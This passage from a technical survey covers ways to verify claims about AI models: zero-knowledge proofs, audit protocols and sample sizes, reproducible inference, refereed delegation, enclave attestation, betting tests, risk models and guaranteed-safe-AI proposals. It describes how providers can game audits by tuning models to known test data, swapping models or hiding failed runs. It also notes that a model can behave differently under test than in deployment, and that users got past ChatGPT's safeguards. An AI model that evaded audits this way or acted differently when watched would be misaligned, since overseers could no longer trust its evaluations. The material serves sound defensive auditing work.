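The zkLLMPoT times are sums of separate benchmarks for the main operations, run on artificial data with the right dimensions. Liang and colleagues did not time a complete proof. They list the time to commit to the weights separately, and it was 138 to 206 seconds for the four smaller models. A developer commits to the weights once and can reuse the commitment in later audits.

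Wang has timed only individual components of ZK-DeepSeek, his version of DeepSeek-V3. The multiplication in the table took nearly 57 hours to prove, and it is one of eleven in the attention part of a single layer. The prover ran on an ordinary processor, and Wang expects a version for graphics processors to be faster by several orders of magnitude.

Xia and colleagues also ran the public zkLLM code on a 7-billion-parameter model. One layer took 47.8 seconds with 2,048 tokens, which would mean about 25 minutes for all 32 layers. That is almost twice the time the zkLLM paper reported for a model nearly twice as large, though on different hardware and with a different version of the code. The company Attestable reports in a blog post that it can prove 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor. That is about 20 times the speed per token reported in the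 zkLLM paper.

### Proofs of inference, training and audit results

A proof of inference, such as those from zkLLM and DeepProve, establishes that a committed model produced a given output from a given input. It protects customers against a provider that advertises one model and secretly serves a cheaper one, but it doesn't establish that the committed model is any good. Xia and colleagues mention research showing that a provider can choose weights for a large model that make it do only a small model's work, and the proof still passes.

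In a proof of training, the developer commits to the training data and proves that each update to the weights followed the declared procedure, so proving time grows with the number of steps. The Kaizen system needs 882 seconds per step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 102 days. Proofs of fine-tuning have reached larger models because they can use low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Proving one such step took Xia and colleagues 253 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, about 11,000 times as long as running the step, and 327 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model.

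Even with a complete proof of training, the developer still chooses the data. Luck and colleagues note that this weakens proofs of differentially private training, which adds noise so that the model reveals little about any one person in the data. The privacy guarantee depends on assumptions about the data that the proof doesn't check. A possible remedy is to have each person sign their own record and have the developer prove that the signatures are valid, but nobody has yet worked out how to do this efficiently and securely.

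An audit proof covers only a property of the finished model, not its training history. Liang and colleagues call their system a proof of training, but it is an audit proof. It proves a committed model's score on texts that the auditor chooses, so it takes the same amount of computation whether the model was trained for a thousand steps or a million. The auditor also chooses what the score measures, which can be the model's average error in predicting the next word, the gap between two groups of people, or how the model responds to harmful requests.

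### The proof covers a quantised model

zkLLMPoT, ZK-DeepSeek and every prover that Xia and colleagues measured work on quantised models, whose numbers are integers or fixed-point fractions. The table has no times for models in their original floating-point format, which takes a lot of computation to express in a proof.

ZK-DeepSeek stores its weights as 32-bit and 64-bit integers, so it takes up 2.5 terabytes, compared with 680 gigabytes for the original, even though quantising usually makes a model smaller. Wang also replaced some very rare values with approximations. A proof about ZK-DeepSeek therefore doesn't cover a company that serves the original model.

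The company can avoid this mismatch by serving the integer model itself. Xia and colleagues cite evidence that small language models that use 12-bit integers give nearly the same output as the originals. Researchers don't yet know whether such formats also work well for training.

The software needs checking too. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues modified for speed, the code did not tie the values of the weights to the claim, so they could change weights and the proof still passed. The fault was in the code, not the mathematics, but a customer who relied on that checker would have had no protection against a swapped model.

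### A model can pass the audit and fail on fresh data

In July 2026 Luck and colleagues reported that a provider who knew the audit data in advance could pass an audit for 99% accuracy with a model that was less than 30% accurate on fresh data from the same source. They examined nine published schemes for auditing hidden models and found six at least partly exposed to this problem. The published descriptions of three of the six don't make clear when the provider sees the test, but they suggest using public data, which any provider can study beforehand.

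One of the three schemes that resisted makes the provider commit to its model before the test data are revealed. It also requires both sides to deposit money, and the provider loses its deposit if it can't prove the promised accuracy. The other two can check the model's answers to real customers while it is in use.

Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in the exposed schemes is not broken. The proof establishes the model's score on the test cases, but the auditor wants to know how well the model will do on other cases. The auditor can infer this statistically from the score only if the test cases are independent of the model, and a provider that has seen the test cases can build a model that depends on them.

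### Commit first, then draw the test

The remedy starts with a new definition of security, based on the model's true error rate, meaning its error rate over the distribution from which future cases come. A model whose true error rate is within the agreed limit must pass with high probability. A model whose true error rate is above a slightly looser limit must fail with high probability, whatever feasible strategy the provider uses. The commitment must still be binding, and the proof must still hide the weights.

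The looser limit is necessary because no finite test can reliably distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 5.01%. Suppose the agreed limit is 5% and the auditor allows a margin of one percentage point for chance. The company has to prove that its model's error rate on the test is at most 6%. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less will probably pass, and one above 7% will probably fail. The definition gives no guarantee for true error rates between 5% and 7%.

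In Luck and colleagues' commit-sample-prove protocol, the provider first commits to the model. The auditor then draws test cases at random from the distribution and sends them to the provider, which proves the committed model's score on them. Because the provider commits before the cases are drawn, it cannot adapt the model to the test, so the test cases are independent of the model.

They prove that this protocol meets their definition with any binding and hiding commitment and any proof system that has the usual three properties. The chance that a bad model passes is at most the chance of a misleading sample plus the chance of a forged proof. A misleading sample is far more likely than a forged proof. Auditors commonly accept a few percent chance of a misleading sample, while Liang and colleagues estimate about 127 bits of security for their proofs, so a forgery would take on the order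 of 2¹²⁷ operations.

A commitment is binding only in practice, which complicates the argument. In principle, a provider could hold several models that match one commitment and pick whichever suits the test. The argument rules this out with a thought experiment in which someone extracts the provider's model, draws a second random test and extracts again. If both extractions give the same model, the second test is independent of it and will probably expose the model if it is bad. If they give different models, the provider has found two that match one commitment, which binding makes infeasible.

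The auditor can use each test only once, because the provider sees the cases during the audit. Luck and colleagues conclude that a secure audit is unlikely if it uses public test data or reuses data that the provider has largely seen. An auditor can gather new cases for every audit, but this is slow and expensive in fields such as medicine. Secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result without showing one another their inputs, could keep the cases hidden during the audit, but would require more cryptography. A third option is to audit continuously on customers' own queries.

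The three schemes that allow public data are easy to repair because their proofs fit directly into the new protocol. Proofs of differentially private training are not easy to repair because they involve no test set for the auditor to draw.

### How many fresh examples an audit needs

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far a sample can mislead. If an auditor draws n independent cases, the chance that the model's accuracy on them exceeds its true accuracy by δ or more is at most

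e^(−2nδ²).

For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(20) / (2δ²).

With a margin of one percentage point, δ is 0.01 and n is 14,979. If a committed model scores 96% on that many fresh cases, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that its true accuracy is at least 95%. Luck and colleagues use a two-sided version of the inequality, which also covers the chance that the test understates a model's accuracy and so needs 18,445 cases.

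The number of test cases required grows quickly as the margin shrinks. A margin of two points requires 3,745 cases, and half a point requires 59,915. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true error rate, so it requires more cases than necessary when errors are rare. If a model passes 299 cases with no failures, that is enough to bound its failure rate below 1%.

Fairness audits need more data. Luck and colleagues show that when an auditor wants to limit the difference between two groups' approval rates, the result depends on the size of the smaller group in the sample. By their formula, the auditor needs about 22,000 cases from the smaller group to keep the sampling error in each group's rate to one percentage point. If that group makes up a tenth of the population, a random sample has to contain about 220,000 cases.

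Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. A provider that fails can commit to another model and ask for a new test. With a 5% chance of error per audit, the chance that at least one of 20 bad models passes can be as high as 64%. Because the auditor receives every commitment, it can count the attempts and demand more evidence. Cutting the chance of error per audit to one in a thousand takes about 34,500 cases, and the chance that any bad model passes in 20 attempts is then at most 2%.

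With these sample sizes, the proofs take a long time to compute. If each case were a text of 512 tokens, and each proof took the 41 to 59 seconds that Liang and colleagues estimate for their smaller models, 15,000 cases would take 7 to 10 days on one graphics processor. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they would take about 23 days. A developer can divide the work among many processors, and proving similar cases in batches would reduce the total. The time needed may be acceptable for an audit before a product's release. Scaramuzza and colleagues similarly conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs suit audits on demand, and that methods needing less computation are often better for a constant stream of requests.

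### From the audited model to the model in use

The audit doesn't show which model produced a later answer unless the company also proves that answer, as in step 4. At current proving speeds, few services could do this for every request. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system called Immaculate, in which the provider commits to all its answers but proves only a random sample. If a provider used a cheaper model for a tenth of its answers, checking 29 randomly chosen answers would reveal this with 95% probability. Attestation by secure hardware can cover every answer with much less overhead.

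Neither the audit nor the later proofs can establish that the test measures the harm in question. The insurance audit measures how often the model's decisions match those labelled correct. If those labels come from years in which the company wrongly rejected a certain group, a 96% accurate model will keep rejecting that group. A language model might refuse 99% of the harmful requests in a test, but the score doesn't measure how much damage the remaining 1% could do. A customer also has to trust that the auditor drew the cases fairly and only after receiving the commitment.

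The sample-size calculation assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. An audit based on ordinary claims gives no guarantee for the weeks after a flood, when thousands of unusual claims arrive. The commitment stops a company from swapping models between testing and deployment, but the same model can still behave differently in the two settings if something in its input distinguishes them. An auditor can guard against this by drawing test cases from real use and adding new ones as use changes.

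## Re-running an evaluation or attesting that it was run

A zero-knowledge proof of a test score can take days to compute. It is often simpler for a developer to give outsiders everything they need to run the test again. This works for any AI system that the outsiders can run, and it needs no new mathematics. If the model has to stay secret, a secure processor can run the test and sign the result.

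### What an outsider needs to repeat a test

The model and the questions are not enough. Each item in the table removes one way for a repeated run to differ from the original, or for the original to mislead:

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model weights, or an exact version name | The vendor updates the model behind the same name |
| Prompts, tools and permissions | Different wording or tools change the answers |
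| Sampling settings and random seeds | The model draws different words |
| Scoring code | Two people mark the same answer differently |
| Software versions and hardware | Numbers round differently |
| Raw logs of every run | Nobody can recount the failures or notice a missing run |
| A plan registered in advance | The developer picks the measure or the stopping point after seeing the results |

An outsider who has only a version name must trust the vendor to keep serving the same model under it.

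The agent-pipeline experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues shows why the plan matters. Before collecting their main results, they recorded their hypotheses, sample sizes, sampling settings and the findings that would count against the hypotheses. They predicted that agents' failures would overlap less if the second agent ran a different model, and even less if that model came from another vendor. They reported that the second prediction failed.

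Without a plan, the researchers could have drawn other conclusions from the same data. For example, they could have reported that shared failures are more common between models from different vendors. Of the missions on which either agent failed, both failed on 79.4% when the models came from different vendors and 73.6% when they were different models from one vendor. This difference disappears when overlap is measured by the odds ratio, which is not distorted when one agent fails more often. The plan's date comes from the researchers' own code repository, where authors can set dates themselves, so a sceptic would prefer a registry that someone else runs.

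Evidence also goes out of date. Srivastava proposes that every test result carry an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. If the developer changes a refund limit, for example, the results that depend on it lapse and the others stay valid.

### Why a model gives different answers to the same prompt

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and normally draws one at random. Setting its temperature to 0 makes it always take the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

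In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting to an open Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

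The underlying cause is rounding, which makes a floating-point sum depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab points out that, contrary to a common assumption, the unpredictable finishing times of a graphics processor's cores do not change this order when a language model generates text. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one processor gives exactly the same bits each time.

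The order changes because a server processes many users' requests together, in a batch. Each core can add up a whole sum by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts. The answer a user gets can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The sums usually differ in the last digits, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one is chosen, and all the later text builds on that choice.

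The solution is to make the computation batch-invariant, which *CoRun* (2026) defines as giving a request the same output regardless of the other requests in its batch and its position among them. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by rewriting the kernels that add up long lists of numbers. (These kernels are small programs that each perform one operation on a graphics processor, and are unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) For example, when a model attends to 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might divide them into four groups of 250 in one batch and a different number of groups in another. The new kernel always uses groups of 256, which gives three full groups and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

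### What identical answers cost

The first batch-invariant kernels were slow. Generating 1,000 short texts with an 8-billion-parameter model took Thinking Machines Lab 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, adopted the approach. But *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for a repeatable answer forced its whole batch through the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%.

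By November 2026 the slowdown from making outputs repeatable had fallen sharply. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation arises because the software that chooses among them bases its choice on the batch. The paper's system finds the few batch-dependent values that affect this choice and fixes them before the server starts. On two models, each running on four graphics processors, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software. The repeatable modes built into SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch instead and adds 5.4% to 6.9% to vLLM's running time.

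Xin and colleagues also gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,319 school mathematics problems under three levels of server load. With the standard software, the model's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, but its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Someone confirming a published accuracy can therefore tolerate the variation, but it is a bigger obstacle to checking whether a particular answer in the log came from the model.

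Even with batch invariance, two parties using Detent get identical answers only if they use the same model, software build, type and number of processors, and fixed values. The best values depend on the traffic. In the worst case, values tuned for short chats took more than four times as long on lengthy documents as values tuned for those documents. A developer could run an evaluation with one set of values and the public service with another. Each would be repeatable, but their answers could differ.

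### Settling a dispute by recomputing one step

When two parties can reproduce each other's runs exactly, a referee can settle a disagreement without repeating the whole computation. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) developed the method in *Refereed delegation of computation* for a client with little computing power that hires several servers it doesn't trust.

Suppose two servers run the same program from the same starting state on the same input and report different results. To find a step where they diverged, a referee asks each for a short fingerprint of its state at the halfway point. If the fingerprints match, the servers diverged in the second half, and otherwise they diverged in the first. The referee then halves that part in the same way, and continues until one step remains. For a program with a million steps this takes 20 rounds, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The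 servers agree on the state before the remaining step and disagree on the state after it, so the referee recomputes that step and rejects any server that got it wrong.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) adapts the method to neural networks. Fingerprints are short, so each party sends a series of them at once instead of halving the range. With 100 per round, three rounds narrow a million training steps down to one. The parties then send fingerprints for every operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first operation whose fingerprints differ. Recomputing that operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

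The parties do more work than the referee because they have to rerun the disputed stretch of training between rounds to produce finer fingerprints. With 20 saved checkpoints per round, this extra work is less than 6% of the original training. With 100 it falls to about 1%, but the checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model then take up several terabytes.

Two people who run the same 1,000-question test on a model and get different scores could use the same idea. They would compare the model's answers question by question, choose one that differs, find the first token that differs within it, and then find the first operation that gave different numbers.

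The method works only if honest parties get identical bits, even on different processors. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that ensures this by performing each addition in a fixed order. It increased the running time of a 1-billion-parameter model by 58% on one type of processor and by 218% on another with less memory. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the increase was 98%. The library worked only with 32-bit numbers and a single processor, whereas large models normally use shorter numbers and many processors. Two parties also have to run the program, which at least doubles the total computation, but this is still far less than a cryptographic proof of the same run would require.

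*TAO* doesn't require a rerun to match the original bit for bit. A provider publishes a result, and anyone who reruns the model and finds a difference too large to be rounding error can challenge it within a set period. The two sides then narrow their dispute to one operation, as in Verde. A referee first checks whether the provider's numbers lie within the worst-case rounding error for that operation. If this doesn't settle the dispute, a small committee reruns the operation and votes, using error limits that were measured on real processors and are 100 to 1,000 times tighter. In tests, up to 2.4% of attacks that hid changes within the permitted error succeeded against the worst-case limits alone, and none succeeded against the measured limits. The tighter check depends on an honest majority of the committee. *TAO* slows normal operation by only 0.3%.

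Refereed delegation gives the right answer if at least one party is honest and does the work. If both parties are dishonest and their results differ, the referee will expose one of them but may accept the other's false result. Two parties that give the same false result never trigger a dispute, and this risk is greater if they share a data centre or a financial interest. Both parties must also have the model's weights, which rules out most tests of secret models by outside critics.

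### Attestation for models that stay secret

Schnabl and colleagues address this case with secure hardware. In Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, the model's owner and the auditor load their files into an enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts. Neither can see the other's files, and the operator of the computer can't see either's. An audit has five steps:

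1. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates a pair of encryption keys.
2. The processor signs a statement of which image it loaded and which public key the enclave created.
3. The owner and the auditor check the statement. The owner then encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can read them, and the auditor does the same with the test questions and scoring code.
4. The enclave runs the test.
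5. The processor signs a second statement, which contains fingerprints of the weights, questions and scoring code together with the result. The enclave publishes it in a log that anyone can read.

The same kind of enclave can later serve the model to customers and sign each answer. The signature links the answer to the audited weights and their score, so a customer can detect a swapped model without a zero-knowledge proof for every request.

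*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the reader of such a statement. The signature must trace back to the chip manufacturer. The fingerprint of the software must match a version the reader already trusts. The statement must also contain a random number the reader has just chosen, so that nobody can reuse an old statement. These checks take little computing, but deciding whether to trust the software version takes longer, because someone has to read the public code and rebuild the image from it.

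Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service. It ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three tests: general knowledge, summarising, and responses to toxic messages. The enclave had no graphics processor and limited memory, so they reduced the weights to 4 bits each. They compared it with ordinary computers:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Knowledge score |
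|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores, 4-bit weights | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit weights | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, 4-bit weights | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, graphics processor, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

At the enclave's speed, a 1,000-token answer takes nine minutes. The enclave run cost about 48 times as much as using a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but that figure matches the price of the four-core run without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from using an ordinary processor, since the enclave only roughly doubled the price of running on the same cores. The researchers expect an overhead of about five times with graphics processors that support enclaves, but in 2025 that support did not extend across several graphics processors, which large models need. Microsoft now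 offers language models on secure hardware as a commercial service, according to Bicakci.

The first three rows also show that an attested score may not be repeatable. The same 4-bit model scored between 48.6% and 52.6%, a difference Schnabl and colleagues attribute to random sampling. The signature would be equally valid for any of these scores, so a developer could run the test several times and publish the best result unless the auditor fixes the seed or counts the attempts.

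The enclave can also sign a statement that it produced the 4-bit weights from the original ones. The researchers suggest that the developer could then audit the 4-bit model and deploy the original. But the signature only proves where the 4-bit weights came from, and judging by the scores in the table, the two models can perform quite differently.

### Trust in the chip and the machine

Someone who accepts an attestation trusts the hardware vendor to have designed the processor correctly, kept its signing keys safe and signed only true statements. In the prototype, Amazon both supplied the secure hardware and ran the data centre.

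Attestation also depends on the physical machine, and attackers have got around the protection of several secure processors. They have done this by measuring side effects of a computation, such as patterns in the encrypted memory, by sending the processor malicious interrupts, and by manipulating the memory so that two addresses led to the same place. A machine's operator is often in the best position to tamper with it, and in an audit the operator could be the developer. An attacker who obtains a processor's signing key can sign false statements that look the same as true ones. A vendor that learns of a weakness can stop vouching for the affected versions, but this doesn't show which earlier results were false.

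Running the audit on hardware from several vendors makes a false result harder to produce, because an attacker would have to break every vendor's hardware. Schnabl and colleagues note that it also puts the model weights and test questions at greater risk, since an attacker could steal them by breaking any one vendor's hardware.

The threat model also leaves out attacks that block communication, so the machine's operator might be able to stop a bad result from reaching the public log. An auditor could deal with this by announcing each run beforehand and counting a missing result as a failure.

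Like a zero-knowledge proof, an attestation does not show how good the test is. In Bicakci's example, an agency uses a language model to help assess grant applications. The attestation can show that the agency used the declared model and scoring rules on an unaltered application, but not that the assessment was fair.

### A test that stays valid whenever it stops

The statistics may depend on when the developer decided to stop, whether an outsider reruns the trials or a processor signs them. Suppose a developer wants to show that a system succeeds on more than 90% of tasks. With a fixed plan, 29 successes in 29 trials are enough for 95% confidence. But if the developer starts again after every failure, even a system that succeeds exactly 90% of the time will eventually produce 29 successes in a row, after about 200 trials on average.

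A betting test lets the developer stop at any time. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies the stake by 1.1 after each success and by 0.1 after each failure, and declares success if the stake ever reaches 20. Anyone can recompute the stake from the list of outcomes:

| Outcomes so far | Stake |
|---|---|
| 10 successes | 2.59 |
| 20 successes | 6.73 |
| 31 successes | 19.19 |
| 32 successes | 21.11 |
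| 31 successes and 1 failure | 1.92 |
| 56 successes and 1 failure | 20.80 |

A perfect record therefore needs 32 trials, three more than the fixed plan. A record with one failure needs 57, whereas a plan that allowed one failure from the start would need 46.

To see why the threshold is 20, suppose the system's chance of success is exactly 90%. The average multiplier is then

0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1,

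so the bet is fair, and with a lower chance of success it loses money on average. No rule for stopping can turn fair or losing bets into an expected profit. If the stake had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, a gambler who stopped there would have an expected stake of more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. A system that doesn't exceed 90% therefore passes with a probability of at most 5%, however often the developer looks at the results. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. When Bhardwaj and colleagues tried a test of this kind with bets of different sizes, the rate of false passes was never above 4.71%.

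The argument only requires that, for a system that should fail the test, the chance that the next trial succeeds is at most 90%, whatever happened in the earlier trials. The trials don't have to be independent. For example, failures can come in clusters, as long as the chance of success stays within that limit.

The same condition limits what a pass proves. A developer who puts 32 easy tasks first may reach 20 with a system that fails most of the hard ones. It is then correct to conclude that the chance of success exceeded 90% on some trials, but those were the easy ones. For the result to cover the whole set of tasks, the auditor should draw each task at random from that set, and the system should stay the same throughout.

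The developer can choose other multipliers, as long as it does so before the outcome and 0.9 times the success multiplier plus 0.1 times the failure multiplier is at most 1. The most aggressive choice multiplies the stake by 1/0.9 after a success and by 0 after a failure. The system then passes after 29 straight successes, the same number the fixed plan requires, but can no longer pass after a single failure. The multipliers 1.1 and 0.1 are best for a system that succeeds 99% of the time, which passes after about 43 trials on average. With these multipliers, the stake tends to shrink if the true success rate is below about 96%. For a system that succeeds 93% of the time, the best multipliers are about 1.033 and 0.7, and the test takes about 545 trials on average.

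Anyone can check the multiplication, but the list of outcomes must also be complete. Deleting a single failure makes the final stake ten times as large. The developer can prevent suspicion of deletions by publishing each outcome as it happens, or by having an enclave sign the log. A developer can also hide failures by keeping several logs and showing only the successful one. If the stake reaches 20 in one of 20 logs and falls to almost nothing in the rest, a critic who knows about all of them can average the stakes. The average is about 1, so the successful log is no evidence.

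### Re-running the arithmetic of a risk model

A failure rate doesn't say how much harm the failures cause. Quantitative risk models combine it with other numbers, and their authors can publish the calculation for others to repeat. Srivastava's model of November 2026 gives the expected loss from one use of a system as

P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of the harm.

Suppose a refund agent makes a serious mistake on 1% of requests, the company's checks miss 10% of these mistakes, and each missed mistake costs $200 on average. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.1 × $200 = $0.20 per request. Srivastava also works through a refund-agent example and supplies a script that reproduces every number in it.

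An outsider who runs the script can confirm that the calculation follows from the inputs. But Srivastava made up the inputs for illustration, so the result is not evidence about any real system. Nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions. For a real system, each factor would need its own evidence. Ordinary trials can measure the failure rate. To measure how often the checks miss a mistake, testers have to cause mistakes deliberately and see which ones get through. The cost of a missed mistake has to come from records of actual losses.

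For rare or new kinds of harm, such as a large AI-assisted cyberattack, there may be no trials or loss records. Modellers then have to rely on experts' estimates, and outsiders can check much less. Suppose three experts put the chance that an attack succeeds at 1%, 5% and 30%. The ordinary average is 12%, the median is 5%, and the geometric mean, the cube root of the three numbers' product, is 5.3%. If the modellers publish each expert's answer, a sceptic can recompute all three figures and see that using the ordinary average instead of either of the others more than doubles the estimated risk, but can't tell from this which expert is right.

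Uncertainty in the estimates also multiplies. If each of the three factors in the refund example could be three times too high or too low, the expected loss could be anywhere from less than one cent to $5.40 per request. A simulation that draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges will describe this spread precisely, and anyone who uses the same random seed can reproduce the result exactly. But if all the experts have overlooked the same kind of attack, the true risk can still lie outside the range.

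Even with perfect inputs, an expected loss leaves out information that a decision may need. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $200 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $200,000 both have an expected loss of $0.20. Srivastava therefore reports losses under stress and in extreme cases separately. The model also keeps harm from intended use or misuse apart from harm that follows a failure. An agent that helps a criminal exactly as asked may not have failed any test, and it would then add nothing to the failure formula.

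## Proposals to require proofs of safety for whole AI systems

Some researchers want developers of powerful AI to prove claims about a system's effects on the world before anyone runs it. Such claims go further than a certificate for a collision-avoidance network, which does not establish that two aircraft will stay apart, or an audit of a language model, which does not establish that its answers do no harm. The best-known version of this proposal is guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who worked on proofs for the verifier Marabou.

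### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, and outsiders can check this guarantee.

One of the paper's examples is screening orders for synthetic DNA. The specification forbids making sequences that someone could use to produce a pathogen or toxin. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. A sequence can be made only if its risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit. The AI that designs or screens the sequences can remain a black box, because the verifier may check each output instead of the network.

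Without a world model, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. It could show that a DNA design program never outputs any of 500 listed sequences, but not that a sequence missing from the list is harmless.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give enough confidence in the safety of the most dangerous systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car may complete a million miles without an accident, but that record becomes weaker evidence of safety if other drivers later become more aggressive around such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that engineers with better theory have since reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports having a theory, but bridge engineers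 can measure the loads and materials their theory describes, and nobody yet has comparable measurements for "harm".

### Verification from level 0 to level 10

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of the guarantee they give:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests that allows comparison between systems |
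| 3 | Tests generated at random from templates |
| 4 | An automated search for failures that adapts to the system's outputs |
| 5 | The same kind of search, also guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | Sampling that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | The coverage of level 6, with likely failures tried early |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
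| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They count levels 8, 9 and 10 as strong guarantees. The reachability certificates for decision models belong at level 9, because they give a sound bound relative to a model. A zero-knowledge proof that a hidden model passed a standard test stays at level 2 however strong the cryptography is, because it proves only a test score.

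The authors regard level 9 as enough for a formal proof, although level 10 sounds safest. People don't need to read the proof if they understand the program that checks it, and that program can be a few hundred lines long.

The world model and the specification are rated on separate scales, so a level-9 proof can still depend on a weak model or specification. The world-model scale starts with no model and rises through black-box simulators, models that human experts have fully audited, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics. At the top level, the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed. A rule that a program never outputs a stored password could be a specification of this kind. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a formal statement of everything people might want in any context.

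### Why people would only have to trust a small checker

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, had made a more sweeping proposal in *Provably Safe Systems*. They want powerful AI to consist of proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that it obeys its host's rules. Producing such code takes four steps: finding the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI. AI could do the rest, but must not write the program that checks the proof.

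Like other certificates, a proof can be hard to find but easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, but Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof language Metamath that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. An untrustworthy AI could therefore search for the proof, because a sound checker would reject any supposed proof of a false statement, however intelligent the AI.

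Breaking a proof into parts makes it far easier to find. If finding a proof of length n takes about 2ⁿ attempts, a proof of length 40 takes about a trillion attempts, while two proofs of length 20 take about two million in total. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to be good at dividing proofs this way, just as human programmers are good at splitting a large program into small functions.

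Under these proposals, hardware would enforce the requirement for proofs. Processors, drones and DNA synthesis machines would not run anything without a valid proof. Someone planning an attack with a biological virus would have to get past separate checks in the design software, the data centre and the synthesis machine.

Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that the deployed programs would be neural networks, whose workings they consider too messy to verify. Instead, neural networks would discover the algorithms, and AI would convert these into ordinary code. They acknowledge the danger that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might already be as capable as a human in every field. As an alternative, they suggest that a second AI could extract the algorithms by studying the first one's weights. The work on compact proofs for small transformers shows that this kind of extraction is still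 at an early stage.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (2023) makes too strong a claim in its title. It argues that a computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it. This is true in principle, since checking every state would prove any property that holds. But the number of states doubles with each extra bit of memory, so a property can be true even though nobody can find or store a proof of it. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) is more moderate and treats guaranteed safety as one of several approaches that developers should pursue together.

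### What AI-found proofs had changed by late 2026

In 2023, the weak point of this plan was finding proofs. The best system that Tegmark and Omohundro could cite had proved 82.6% of the theorems in a Metamath collection, all of which people had already proved.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They gave four grounds:

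- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the exported proof.

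The exported file contains only the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original source could not interfere with the last of these checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the code has 175,187 modules and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that an independent checker went through the whole export in just under 28 minutes.

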